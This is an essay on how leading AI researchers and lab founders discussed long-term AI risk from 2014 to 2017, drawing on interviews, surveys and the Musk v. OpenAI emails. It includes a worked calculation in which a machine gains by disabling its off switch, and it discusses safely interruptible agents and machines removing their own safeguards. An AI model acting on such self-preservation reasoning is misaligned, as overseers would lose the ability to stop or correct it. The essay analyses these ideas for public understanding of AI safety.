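In a written answer that Slate Star Codex quotes, LeCun said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far in the future, people still needed to think about it, "design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". His model was the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which started work before genetic engineering became widespread. He asked for these precautions even though he had a reason to play down the danger in public, since he had blamed hype for killing AI four times in five decades.

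Ng thought the problem could be left alone because it was far off, while LeCun thought there was time to prepare for it. But ethics panels are better at making rules than at solving engineering problems. A panel could decide that people must always be able to switch a machine off without being able to tell engineers how to build a highly capable machine that would let them. Russell thought the field was missing this engineering work.

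LeCun had less patience with some of the technical questions. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his response to people who asked what would stop a benevolent superintelligent AI from reprogramming itself to remove its safeguards. He said most of them weren't AI researchers or even computer scientists, which may have been true but didn't answer the question.

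Omohundro's point that machines would resist a change of goal partly answers the question, since a machine whose goal was human survival would keep that goal. But if the machine has a different goal, and the safeguard is a separate rule that blocks the quickest way to achieve it, the machine has a reason to remove the rule. The answer therefore depends on how engineers build the safeguard, which is a question for computer scientists.

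In February 2016 LeCun posted a half-joking argument about AI risk on Facebook. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces the post. LeCun called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely and wrote that any risk was at least a few decades away. He argued that a Terminator-style takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. If someone did build a malevolent general AI, he wrote, people could respond with a narrow AI whose only skill was destroying it. He noted that specialised machines were already superhuman at their tasks, and gave the example of a $30 toy that could beat his readers at chess.

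LeCun labelled the post not really serious, and Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, took the label to apply only to the second AI. Using a narrow AI to defeat a general one would be hard in any case. A chess program can be narrow because chess has fixed rules, but a program built to defeat a general AI would have to cope with anything that AI might do. LeCun also assumed the two machines would have equal computing power, which might not be true if the general AI had a head start.

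The car comparison depends on people knowing how to make brakes and on cars never trying to disable them. Russell worried that nobody knew how to build a reliable way to stop a machine that understood what the stopping mechanism was for.

Muehlhauser agreed that the risk was probably decades away, and pointed out that he and Bostrom had always said so. LeCun's view on timing was closer to theirs than to Brooks's or Ng's.

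### Bengio's ample time and his change of attention

Bengio saw just as little urgency. According to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), he said in 2012 that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, then added, "But ask me again in 10 years." In his answer on precautions, LeCun cited Bengio for the view that "we have quite a bit of time".

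Bengio gave his reasons in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* in January 2016. Knight (2016) asked him whether AI could start improving itself and become difficult to control, and he replied that this was "not how AI is built these days". He said systems learned slowly, from millions of examples, and improved only in very specialised ways. To train self-driving cars, people had to mark the roads and pedestrians in huge numbers of pictures by hand. Humans and animals don't learn like that, so he thought researchers were "missing something big". He wanted machines that could learn without labels, and machines that could read a paragraph and answer any reasonable question about it.

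These are good reasons to think that human-level AI wasn't imminent, but weaker reasons to think it would improve itself slowly once it arrived. If it required a big idea nobody had had yet, the learning methods of 2016 were a poor guide to how it would work. Ng's argument from the shortage of labelled data had the same weakness. Bengio did limit his claim to the present by saying "these days".

MIT Technology Review ran the interview under a subheading saying that people who worried about dangerously intelligent machines misunderstood the state of computer science. Bengio himself was milder. When Knight suggested that it was still important to think about the eventual consequences, he said, "Absolutely." But for the foreseeable future, he was more worried about job losses and about people misusing AI, for example in weapons or in advertising clever enough to manipulate its audience. He wanted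 society to agree on a response and not leave the matter to "the law of the jungle".

A year later Bengio was paying more attention to safety. In January 2017 he spoke to Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, about the Beneficial AI 2017 conference, which had produced the 23 Asilomar principles. He said that the discussions of safe AI had left a strong impression on him and called Russell's proposals "pretty well thought out". When Conn remarked that he didn't seem to have been thinking about the subject quite as much before the conference, Bengio said "True" and explained that he hadn't really known the people who worked on it.

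This is the clearest evidence that any of the three shifted during these years, because it is Bengio's own account. He complained that the conference had paid too little attention to misuse, since most speakers had talked about AI that fails to do what people mean. He thought that people in a violent and unequal society were more likely to use AI irresponsibly or for personal gain, so he counted sharing its wealth as part of safety. He didn't say that he now expected machines to escape control.

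In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a LessWrong thread about the 2016 interview, David Scott Krueger, a PhD student in Bengio's lab, wrote that Bengio "has moved on this issue", and that LeCun and Ng had too. Krueger had discussed the issue with Bengio several times, so he was well placed to judge whether Bengio's views had changed. He gave no details about LeCun or Ng, and their public remarks don't show much change. LeCun was already asking for precautions in 2015, and in 2017 Ng was still comparing worry about AI risk to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

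### Hinton and the hopeless camp

Hinton expected advanced AI to take longer than many of his colleagues did, and was far more pessimistic about the result. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conference at the Royal Society in London where he gave the keynote speech and Bostrom also spoke. An audience member told Bostrom that people wouldn't necessarily be able to contain AI and might end up working for it. Bostrom replied that he was a little frustrated, because one camp thought the problem was probably hopeless, another thought it would more or less solve itself, and both implied that nobody had to make an effort now.

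After the talks, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people, and that he believed agencies such as America's National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology.

Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The magazine's reporter likened this to Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb, that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only once it works.

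The reporter then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton said it was like asking whether a child can control his parents. A baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", he said, but less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton had described two dangers. The first, which also worried Bengio, was that a government could terrorise people with machines that obeyed it perfectly. Solving the control problem would not prevent this, and might even help the government. The second, which Hinton raised in his remark about parents and children, was machines that don't obey. This was Bostrom's main concern.

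Among the British researchers, those who expected general AI soon tended to be more concerned about it, but Hinton was an exception. His earliest date was twenty years after the median year by which researchers in Bostrom's poll gave human-level AI an even chance, yet he sounded more pessimistic than Bostrom. LeCun, the supposed sceptic, asked for precautions, while Hinton proposed none and kept working at Google. Hinton made his remarks at the end of a conference, so they may not have been a considered position. Still, they are a reason not to treat a researcher's choice of career as evidence that he thinks the technology is safe.

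A commenter in the thread about Bengio also distinguished between the sceptics, saying that LeCun and Bengio approved of people thinking about long-term safety while Ng saw no use in predicting more than five years ahead. Another commenter thought it unproductive to put any of them on a "side".

### The argument over built-in drives

LeCun's scepticism depended on his view of where a machine's motives would come from. Popular Science reported in 2015 that he distinguished intelligence from autonomy, as Etzioni had. In his Facebook post, he wrote that a general AI could take over the world only if someone designed it to be malevolent and unstoppable. LeCun (2019) later gave an evolutionary argument for his scepticism in *Don't Fear the Terminator*.

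1. People and other animals want to survive, and some want to dominate others, because evolution favoured ancestors who had those drives.
2. Engineers make AI systems, and the systems don't have to compete to survive and reproduce as animals do.
3. A machine will therefore have such drives only if someone builds them in.
4. A machine without them has no reason to resist people or take control.

It follows that people can avoid the danger by not building the drives in.

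The usual reply is that the third step doesn't follow even if the first two are right, because a machine could protect itself without an instinct to do so. Almost any goal is harder for a machine to achieve once it has been switched off, as in Omohundro's example of the chess robot. Muehlhauser gave LeCun a version of this reply in 2016, writing that the concern was about intermediate goals that happen to harm people, and that he knew of nobody who worried about malevolence.

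The New Yorker cites an example from Bostrom's book that helps to separate the two ideas. In 1981 a program called Eurisko taught itself a naval game by playing ten thousand matches. It won a national tournament with a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. The organisers changed the rules, and the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko evidently had no instinct to preserve its fleet and kept ships afloat only when that helped it win. A much more capable program might likewise protect itself only when this served its goal.

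How often a machine would disable its off switch depends on the details. Suppose a machine completes 10 tasks a day and its objective is to complete as many as possible over the next 100 days. There is a 5 percent chance that its owners will switch it off halfway through. If it leaves the switch alone, it will complete an average of 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 500 = 975 tasks. If it spends a day disabling the switch, it will complete 990. It therefore does better by disabling the switch, even though survival is not part of its objective.

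If the chance of being switched off is only 1 percent, the machine would complete 995 tasks on average by leaving the switch alone, and it has no incentive to disable the switch. It also has no incentive if its objective covers a single day. Even with a 5 percent chance of being switched off at noon, it would complete 9.75 tasks on average, whereas disabling the switch would take all day and leave no time for tasks. The incentive also disappears if the machine has no information about the switch or can't reach it, and designers could weaken the incentive by making the machine uncertain about its objective, as Russell proposed.

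The reply refutes the claim that someone has to build self-preservation in, but it doesn't show that the tendency would be strong in the systems people build. LeCun had a good case about the systems of 2015. An image classifier doesn't plan at all. DeepMind's game-playing program pursued a score, but according to The New Yorker it failed hopelessly at long-range planning and at tasks that required knowledge of the world. It could not work out that somebody might unplug it. However, DeepMind was trying to remove those limitations, because a machine that can plan is more useful. Bostrom doubted that people could escape the problem even by building a machine that only answered yes or no, since it might contain "agent-like processes" that took action to find the answer.

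Machines that didn't evolve would inherit neither aggression nor affection, so the absence of evolution is only partly reassuring. The mother in Hinton's example looks after her baby because of something evolution gave her, and engineers would have to supply good motives like hers as well as avoid bad ones. Bengio raised a related difficulty in 2017, when Conn asked him about the Asilomar principle that designers should be able to assure a machine's alignment with human values. He thought "assured" was too strong. He said that much of what people value is innate, and that machines might not be able to learn it from data and people might not be able to work it out by introspection.

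Hinton later adopted the reply to LeCun. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, Rothman (2023) quotes him as saying that getting more control is a subgoal that "helps with almost all goals". Bengio, in a Q&A on his website, raised a separate problem with relying on people not to build the drives in. He asked readers to estimate the probability that someone, somewhere, would instruct a powerful AI in a way that gave it a strong goal of preserving itself. This could happen even if LeCun was right that sensible engineers wouldn't do it, because it would take only one person.

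## What DeepMind and OpenAI leaders said about long-term risk, 2014–2017

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI were trying to build machines with general intelligence, which other researchers were only speculating about. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI in December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. At least two of them, Legg and Altman, had written that such machines might wipe out humanity. But in public, the companies' leaders usually made only brief, mild statements about the risk. Emails from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show that some of them wrote about it quite differently in private.

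### Legg's early estimates

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), explored AIXI, a theoretical model of an optimal agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it is a clear example of the kind of agent Omohundro described that same year, because its only goal is reward. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence FAQ*, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "something approaching absolute power".

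In 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, Legg told LessWrong that human-level AI had a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. When asked how likely human extinction was if somebody built AI badly, he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within about a year of human-level AI, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

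Legg thought a team of people who understood a human-level machine would probably be the ones to take it well past human ability, and that the machine might then improve itself. He said this self-improvement could happen very fast or turn out to be impossible. He also saw a chicken-and-egg problem in working on safety first, since nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. Ng later gave a similar reason for not working on safety at all. Legg wanted much more money spent on safety, though he doubted that money alone would help.

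He said awareness of the risk was too low, but he was unsure whether wider concern would help. By the time mainstream researchers started to worry, he said, large companies or governments might secretly panic and begin an arms race.

### Google's ethics board

Hassabis was reluctant to sell DeepMind. According to LessWrong's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, he was tired of raising money and chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Facebook had offered more, but he turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3-D printing. Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to make Google agree to an ethics and safety board.

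Little is known about the board that came with the 2014 sale. Google had not published its membership by December 2016, when Nature World News (2016) reported DeepMind co-founder Suleyman's answers to questions about it. He said the board would focus on fully general learning systems, and that the risks it was set up for were decades away. Three or four people were working on the issue. When someone asked what gave Google the right to choose the members without any oversight, he replied that he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, the same question. The report is second-hand and short on detail, but if it is accurate, Suleyman shared his critics' main objection.

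In 2015 DeepMind held a safety board meeting at SpaceX, with guests including Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, who both then put money into OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because he had invited them in good faith, and they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross him".

Hassabis's plan for avoiding disaster was also becoming unworkable. He had imagined gathering the best AI scientists in a secluded research centre, where a single team could build superintelligence carefully without racing anyone. He probably wouldn't have wanted this unless he took the danger seriously. But the plan would also have given one group enormous power, and Musk didn't trust Hassabis with it.

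DeepMind showed that it could run a more open board when it set up a separate one for its work with British hospitals. That board had named members, including Richard Horton, the editor of the Lancet. It first met in June 2016 and was meant to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Its job was easier because the hospital projects already existed and reviewers could inspect them, whereas general AI did not exist. In October 2017 DeepMind also set up a research unit on ethics and society, which could study the effects of AI but could not stop a project.

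### "Decades away"

In interviews, Hassabis usually said that dangerous systems were decades away but that people should start preparing. LeCun and Bengio said much the same.

Hassabis's timescale was longer than Legg's. Legg gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028, which was 13 years away in 2015, and he told TIME in 2023 that he had never changed that forecast. Hassabis may have disagreed with his chief scientist, meant that the danger would come some time after human-level AI, or preferred a figure that wouldn't alarm anybody. His public remarks don't make clear which.

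Suleyman went further in 2015 and rejected apocalyptic talk altogether, presenting AI as a powerful tool whose abilities people would direct and limit. Russell was asking whether people could keep limiting a machine more capable than they were, and Suleyman's view assumes that they could. His remarks also seem at odds with his efforts to get a safety board, though he could want oversight of AI while thinking that the apocalypse was the wrong reason for it. The LessWrong reviewer describes him as consistently concerned about "medium to large risks".

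Hassabis kept talking to people with stronger views than he expressed in public. The New York Times (2018) lists him, Musk, Bostrom, LeCun and Etzioni among the guests at the Future of Life Institute's private 2017 conference at Asilomar, which impressed Bengio.

### Safely interruptible agents

DeepMind also published research on part of the control problem. In "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute asked how people could repeatedly interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruption. The Commons committee mentioned this work in its report that autumn.

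Suppose a robot can sort boxes indoors, which earns a reward of 6, or fetch boxes from outside, which earns 10. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone carries the robot back in and it earns nothing. If the robot averages over what happened, fetching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so it learns to stay indoors, even though its owners only wanted to keep it dry.

The solution is to treat an interruption as a brief override of the robot's choices, and to stop the override from affecting what the robot learns about the value of its own choices. Q-learning, a common method, already does this. After each step, it updates its estimate by assuming that the best action will come next, whatever the robot is made to do. Once the robot has finished enough trips to learn what finishing is worth, it values fetching at 10 and keeps going out. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually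 came next, so forced actions pull its estimate down towards 5. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

The robot has no learned reason to avoid its owners. This is a more modest result than Russell and his colleagues wanted from their off-switch game, in which the machine has a positive reason to let people stop it. The method keeps interruptions out of the robot's estimates, which is fairly easy in a simple learner but harder in a machine that can model what switches do and plan around them. Still, researchers inside Google were treating resistance to shutdown as a technical problem the same year Ng was still comparing worry about evil AI to worry about Mars. Researchers elsewhere at Google and at OpenAI published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that year.

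### Altman's two posts

Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, when he wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015. In it, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everybody.

Sam Altman described Bostrom's argument more accurately than many of its critics had, including the point that a machine need not be evil to be dangerous. He pointed out that people wash their hands without wishing the bacteria any harm. He also recalled learning as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often achieve their objective in ways nobody predicted, and he recommended Bostrom's book.

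Altman was much less sure about timing, writing that it was difficult to have strong opinions about whether superhuman AI was ten or a hundred years away. He thought researchers might be completely off track or "one algorithm away". He claimed that machine intelligence was improving at a double exponential rate but gave no measurements, and he admitted that there had been little progress in 40 years on the hardest parts, such as creativity. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to believe that superhuman AI would be very dangerous but was either impossible or definitely very far off. Three months earlier, Brooks had estimated that it was centuries away.

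In the second post, on regulation, Altman wanted governments to watch for groups close to superhuman AI and to have companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network and get a person's approval each time the software improved itself. He doubted that these measures would stop anything except accidental errors. He also wanted a rule that the first superhuman machine must do no harm to humanity, though he conceded that nobody knew how to implement it. He thanked the people who had read his drafts, especially Dario Amodei, who later led a safety team at OpenAI.

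### The launch announcement

Ten months later, Brockman and Sutskever introduced OpenAI in a very different tone. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2015), they described a non-profit that would try to benefit humanity as a whole, with no need to make money and $1 billion in commitments from its funders. They wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", which covers both accidents and misuse. They wrote little else about the danger and did not mention extinction, regulation or machines that resist correction.

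Altman may not have changed his mind. Brockman and Sutskever signed the announcement on behalf of a group whose advisers included Bengio and Pieter Abbeel, one of Russell's co-authors. Few of them had endorsed the claim that AI was humanity's greatest threat.

*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) copied OpenAI's announcement on the day it came out. In that copy, OpenAI hopes to see AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's website today reads "as possible". The original was therefore a little more cautious than the current page suggests, though the word "safely" didn't explain what OpenAI would do if broad distribution was unsafe.

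### The email about openness

The Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) raised that question within a week. It argued that sharing AI widely makes sense if progress is slow and machines are easy to control, because the main danger is then one group having all the power. But Bostrom and others worried about a "hard takeoff", in which a machine as clever as a cow might become far more intelligent than people within weeks. In that case, publishing everything would help whoever was most careless.

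Somebody sent the article to Musk, who passed it on to his colleagues. Sutskever replied on 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, and accepted its logic. He wrote that if a hard takeoff was coming and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. OpenAI should therefore "start being less open" as general AI came nearer (quoted in Fortune, 2024, after OpenAI released the email). He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. Musk's full reply was "Yup," according to VentureBeat.

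The risk from publishing a method depends heavily on how many groups could use it. If each group has a 5 percent chance of building the unsafe version, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Secrecy helps less if rivals are close behind. If making the system safe takes an extra year and another company can work out the method by itself in six months, that company will have the method before the safety work is done.

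Sutskever's readers in 2016 would have had trouble guessing this from the launch announcement, in which OpenAI promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. But OpenAI disclosed part of the idea fairly early, writing on its mission page from this period that in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

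Musk later complained in his lawsuit that OpenAI had become, in effect, a closed subsidiary of Microsoft. OpenAI published the email to show that Musk had known all along that its mission didn't require it to give general AI away. The email supports that point, but it does less to justify everything OpenAI later kept private, because Sutskever's reason for secrecy was the danger of misuse, not commercial advantage.

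### What the lawsuit revealed

Musk filed the suit in 2024, and it went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the jury unanimously found that he had sued too late (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026), and the judge dismissed his claims. The judge had made clear early on that she didn't want a debate about AI's dangers (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026). The evidence on what the founders believed about risk therefore came out of a dispute over money and promises. Each side also released the emails that suited it, so the released emails are a poor sample of what these people wrote to one another.

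In the earliest of the emails, sent on 25 May 2015, three months after his posts, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). If somebody was going to build it regardless, Altman thought it would be better for "someone other than Google" to do so first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, which Musk thought was "probably worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

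Altman had publicly asked governments to slow down "the bad guys" and speed up the good ones, while privately he was thinking about becoming one of the good ones himself. These positions are consistent, but OpenAI's launch announcement mentions only the hope that a leading research institution would put everyone's interests above its own. It omits the wish to develop advanced AI before Google.

The correspondence that reporters have highlighted is much more about who would control general AI than about whether people could control it at all. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He feared that if it won, it would impose a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had the same fear about Musk, who was negotiating for control of a planned for-profit company. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of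 mistrust* quotes their warning to him against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They told Altman that they didn't fully trust his judgment either. Musk replied that this was "the final straw".

The emails are good evidence that the founders privately took general AI very seriously as something they might build, because they worried about who could become a dictator by controlling it. The emails are weaker evidence of what the founders thought of Bostrom and Omohundro's argument, since a machine that obeys its owner perfectly would be the ideal tool for a dictator.

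By 2017 the founders were also discussing how much general AI would cost to build. While working on a program to play the video game Dota 2, they had learned that they needed far more computing power than they had expected. On 12 July Sutskever wrote, in another email that OpenAI has published, that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially each year, but that there was reason to believe general AI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He gave no date, and in the launch announcement he and Brockman had written only that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. But if a company spent $10 million on hardware in the first year and doubled the amount annually, it would have spent a total of $10 billion after ten years, or after seven if it tripled the amount. Musk was more pessimistic about the cost, and wrote to the others in 2018, "This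 needs billions per year immediately or forget it" (quoted in WTOP News, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, 2026).

Discussions of safety inside OpenAI were sometimes heated. At one meeting, Musk called Joshua Achiam, then an intern, a "jackass" for challenging him about it. According to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup*, Amodei helped give Achiam a trophy of a golden donkey's backside, and the judge allowed the jury to see a photograph of it.

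### Why they spoke so carefully

Uncertainty explains some of the caution. Legg put the chance of extinction at 5 to 50 percent, and Altman thought superhuman AI could be anywhere from ten to a hundred years away. People that unsure have good reason to avoid confident public forecasts. But uncertainty is a better reason to be vague about dates than to stay silent about what could happen. Even a 5 percent chance of extinction is frightening, and in 2015 Altman spoke bluntly despite being very unsure.

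The best evidence that recruiting was a motive is Sutskever's comment in the 2016 email that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". He knew how hard companies competed for researchers, since Hassabis and Musk had both tried to hire him the year before. Musk later told an interviewer that Sutskever "went back and forth", as Fortune (2023) reported. The opening section of the launch announcement ends with the hope that OpenAI's goal and structure are what matter most to "the best in the field", so the announcement was partly a job advertisement. However, Sutskever's comment is about openness, and none of these emails contains an instruction to play down the risk to hire people.

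DeepMind's hiring practice is some evidence against that explanation. Legg told TIME that he often brought up the arrival of general AI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He was willing to put off some applicants in private, but a company might still avoid the subject in public if most of the field saw it that way. Legg said that even Hinton and Bengio had thought his forecast "pretty crazy".

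DeepMind's leaders may also have been restrained because Google owned the company and would have been embarrassed if they kept warning the public about their own product. Suleyman's question to Page suggests some tension. But OpenAI had no parent company in 2015, and its announcement was as mild as anything Hassabis said, so ownership can't be the whole explanation.

Fear of regulation is the explanation that fits the record worst. Altman publicly asked for a new government agency, although he also wanted the rules to cause "minimal drag on innovation". DeepMind's leaders may have worried more about regulation than he did, but their reported remarks about the board and about risk don't show it.

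Competition probably influenced the founders' actions more than any of these did. It also made it awkward to speak openly about the risk, since anyone who told the public that AI might kill everyone would soon have to explain why he was building it. Altman's private answer was that somebody would build it anyway and it had better not be Google. Each company could say the same about the other, and Hassabis's plan for a single careful team had depended on nobody reasoning that way. The LessWrong reviewer reads Mallaby as leaning towards the view that a race was inevitable, but isn't convinced, partly because rival countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons. Legg had worried in 2011 that fear of AI might start an arms race, and in 2015 OpenAI's founders set up their laboratory largely because they were afraid of DeepMind.

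## Lists and polls of AI researchers, 2015–2016

In May 2015, two writers published rival collections of AI researchers' views on the risk. Ramez Naam, a former Microsoft employee who had managed AI researchers, quoted four who were unworried. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied with twelve who he thought disagreed with them. In 2016, Etzioni polled senior members of AAAI, and Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published machine-learning papers. Only Grace's team asked researchers about danger without selecting them for their opinions.

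### The rival lists

Writing on Marginal Revolution, Naam pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates weren't AI researchers, and quoted four people who were: Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng. He also argued that companies have good reason not to build sentient machines, since people want a self-driving car that follows directions, not one that might make demands. That may be true, but Bostrom's example of a machine that makes paper clips doesn't depend on the machine being sentient.

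Alexander complained on Slate Star Codex that Naam had quoted the same "cherry-picked" few as everyone else. Everyone on Alexander's own list had to work in AI or machine learning, and be either a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a respected scientist at a big company. They also had to have made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligence, or both.

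Some of the researchers he named were highly influential. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta had co-written the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. He saw a significant chance of human-level AI within his listeners' lifetimes, expected that such machines "will not be under our control", and warned that anyone who made superintelligent slaves would end up with superintelligent adversaries. Jürgen Schmidhuber of the University of Lugano, who built some of the most advanced neural networks of the time, said that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable. He saw a partial answer in Gödel machines, programs that rewrite their own code only after proving that the change serves their original goal. But such a proof would also preserve a bad goal, and Schmidhuber expected other people to build machines with different goals that would then compete.

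David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago is the most surprising name, because he had led the subgroup on long-term fears in AAAI's sceptical 2008–2009 panel. McAllester himself thought machines would inevitably learn to design smarter versions of themselves, possibly within a couple of decades, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". But he expected the early stages of general AI to be safe enough for people to test ways of controlling it.

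Researchers could qualify for Alexander's list just by believing that a singularity was near. Hans Moravec, a former robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon, predicted that machines would surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's evolutionary heirs. Turing and Good, who were also on the list, were dead. The list therefore contained fewer than twelve living researchers who wanted action on the risk.

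Each list soon reached a sympathetic audience. On 24 May, Krakovna (2015) recommended Alexander's list to the Future of Life Institute's readers in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. Four days later, Littman's department at Brown publicised Naam's list in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015).

### Did the two sides differ only on when to start?

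Alexander didn't want his list to suggest a field divided into believers and sceptics. He argued that the two sides disagreed only about when to start preparing for human-level AI, not about when it would arrive. Bostrom and Muehlhauser expected it later than the average researcher in Bostrom's survey did. LeCun wanted precautions, and Horvitz had told National Public Radio that even a small chance of some AI risk scenarios made it worth investing time and effort.

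In a follow-up post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander gave a short version of the case for worrying, which helps to test his claim.

1. If humanity doesn't blow itself up, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will continue until AI is far above human level.
3. Such AI will eventually be so powerful that human survival depends on its goals matching ours.
4. Researchers can do useful work now that improves the chances of getting those goals right.
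5. They should therefore start now, and not wait until the need is obvious.

Only some of the sceptics' objections fit Alexander's account of the disagreement, which implied that they would object mainly to steps 4 and 5. Ng's did, since he saw no productive work to do. But Bishop rejected step 1, and Etzioni and LeCun doubted step 3 because they didn't think intelligence would bring a wish to take control. Some of the researchers also disagreed about timing. Brooks and Ng talked about centuries, Sutton and Schmidhuber about decades.

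So the claim describes the moderates well but leaves out the people who disagreed most. Alexander had picked LeCun and Horvitz to represent the sceptics, just as Naam had picked his four. He also conceded serious differences over how quickly to act, which he said depended mostly on whether AI might improve too fast for anyone to respond. I think that disagreement is more about what AI will do than about when to act.

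### What a list can't show

A dozen eminent names, even with a few doubtful entries, disprove the claim that no real AI researcher was worried, but they can't show how many were. In 2015, 1,634 researchers published papers at NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. Alexander could have found 16 worried researchers there if 1 percent were worried, and more than 800 if half were. His list and Naam's could look the same in either case. Grace (2017) made much the same point in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, writing that a good collection of quotes showed worry was no longer a fringe view but left her without a clear picture of how opinion was distributed.

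Researchers' public statements may also have differed from their private views. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) repeats a story from the conference that impressed Bengio. A postdoc had hidden his interest in AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly researching it too. Russell also said that senior people who had never shown concern in public were privately taking the issue very seriously. These reports are second-hand and come from people who welcomed the news. Researchers who never thought about the subject also left no quotes.

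### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

To get data, Etzioni wrote a one-question anonymous poll, which AAAI sent to 193 of its fellows in March 2016, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. Fellows are senior people chosen by the society for sustained contributions, usually over at least ten years. Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it.

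Eighty (41 percent) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5 percent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 percent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 percent) chose never.

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September under a headline saying that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and 92.5 percent of the fellows had put superintelligence at least that far off or ruled it out. He was more moderate in an interview with Carmichael (2016) in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, where he accepted that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years and denied only that it was urgent.

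In their reply that November, Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 40 years would have given the same answer whether they thought it would probably kill everybody or be harmless. Russell, who did see a danger, had himself answered "more than 25 years". They suggested that Etzioni could as easily have run the headline that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. That would exaggerate in the other direction, since expecting something isn't the same as thinking it inevitable.

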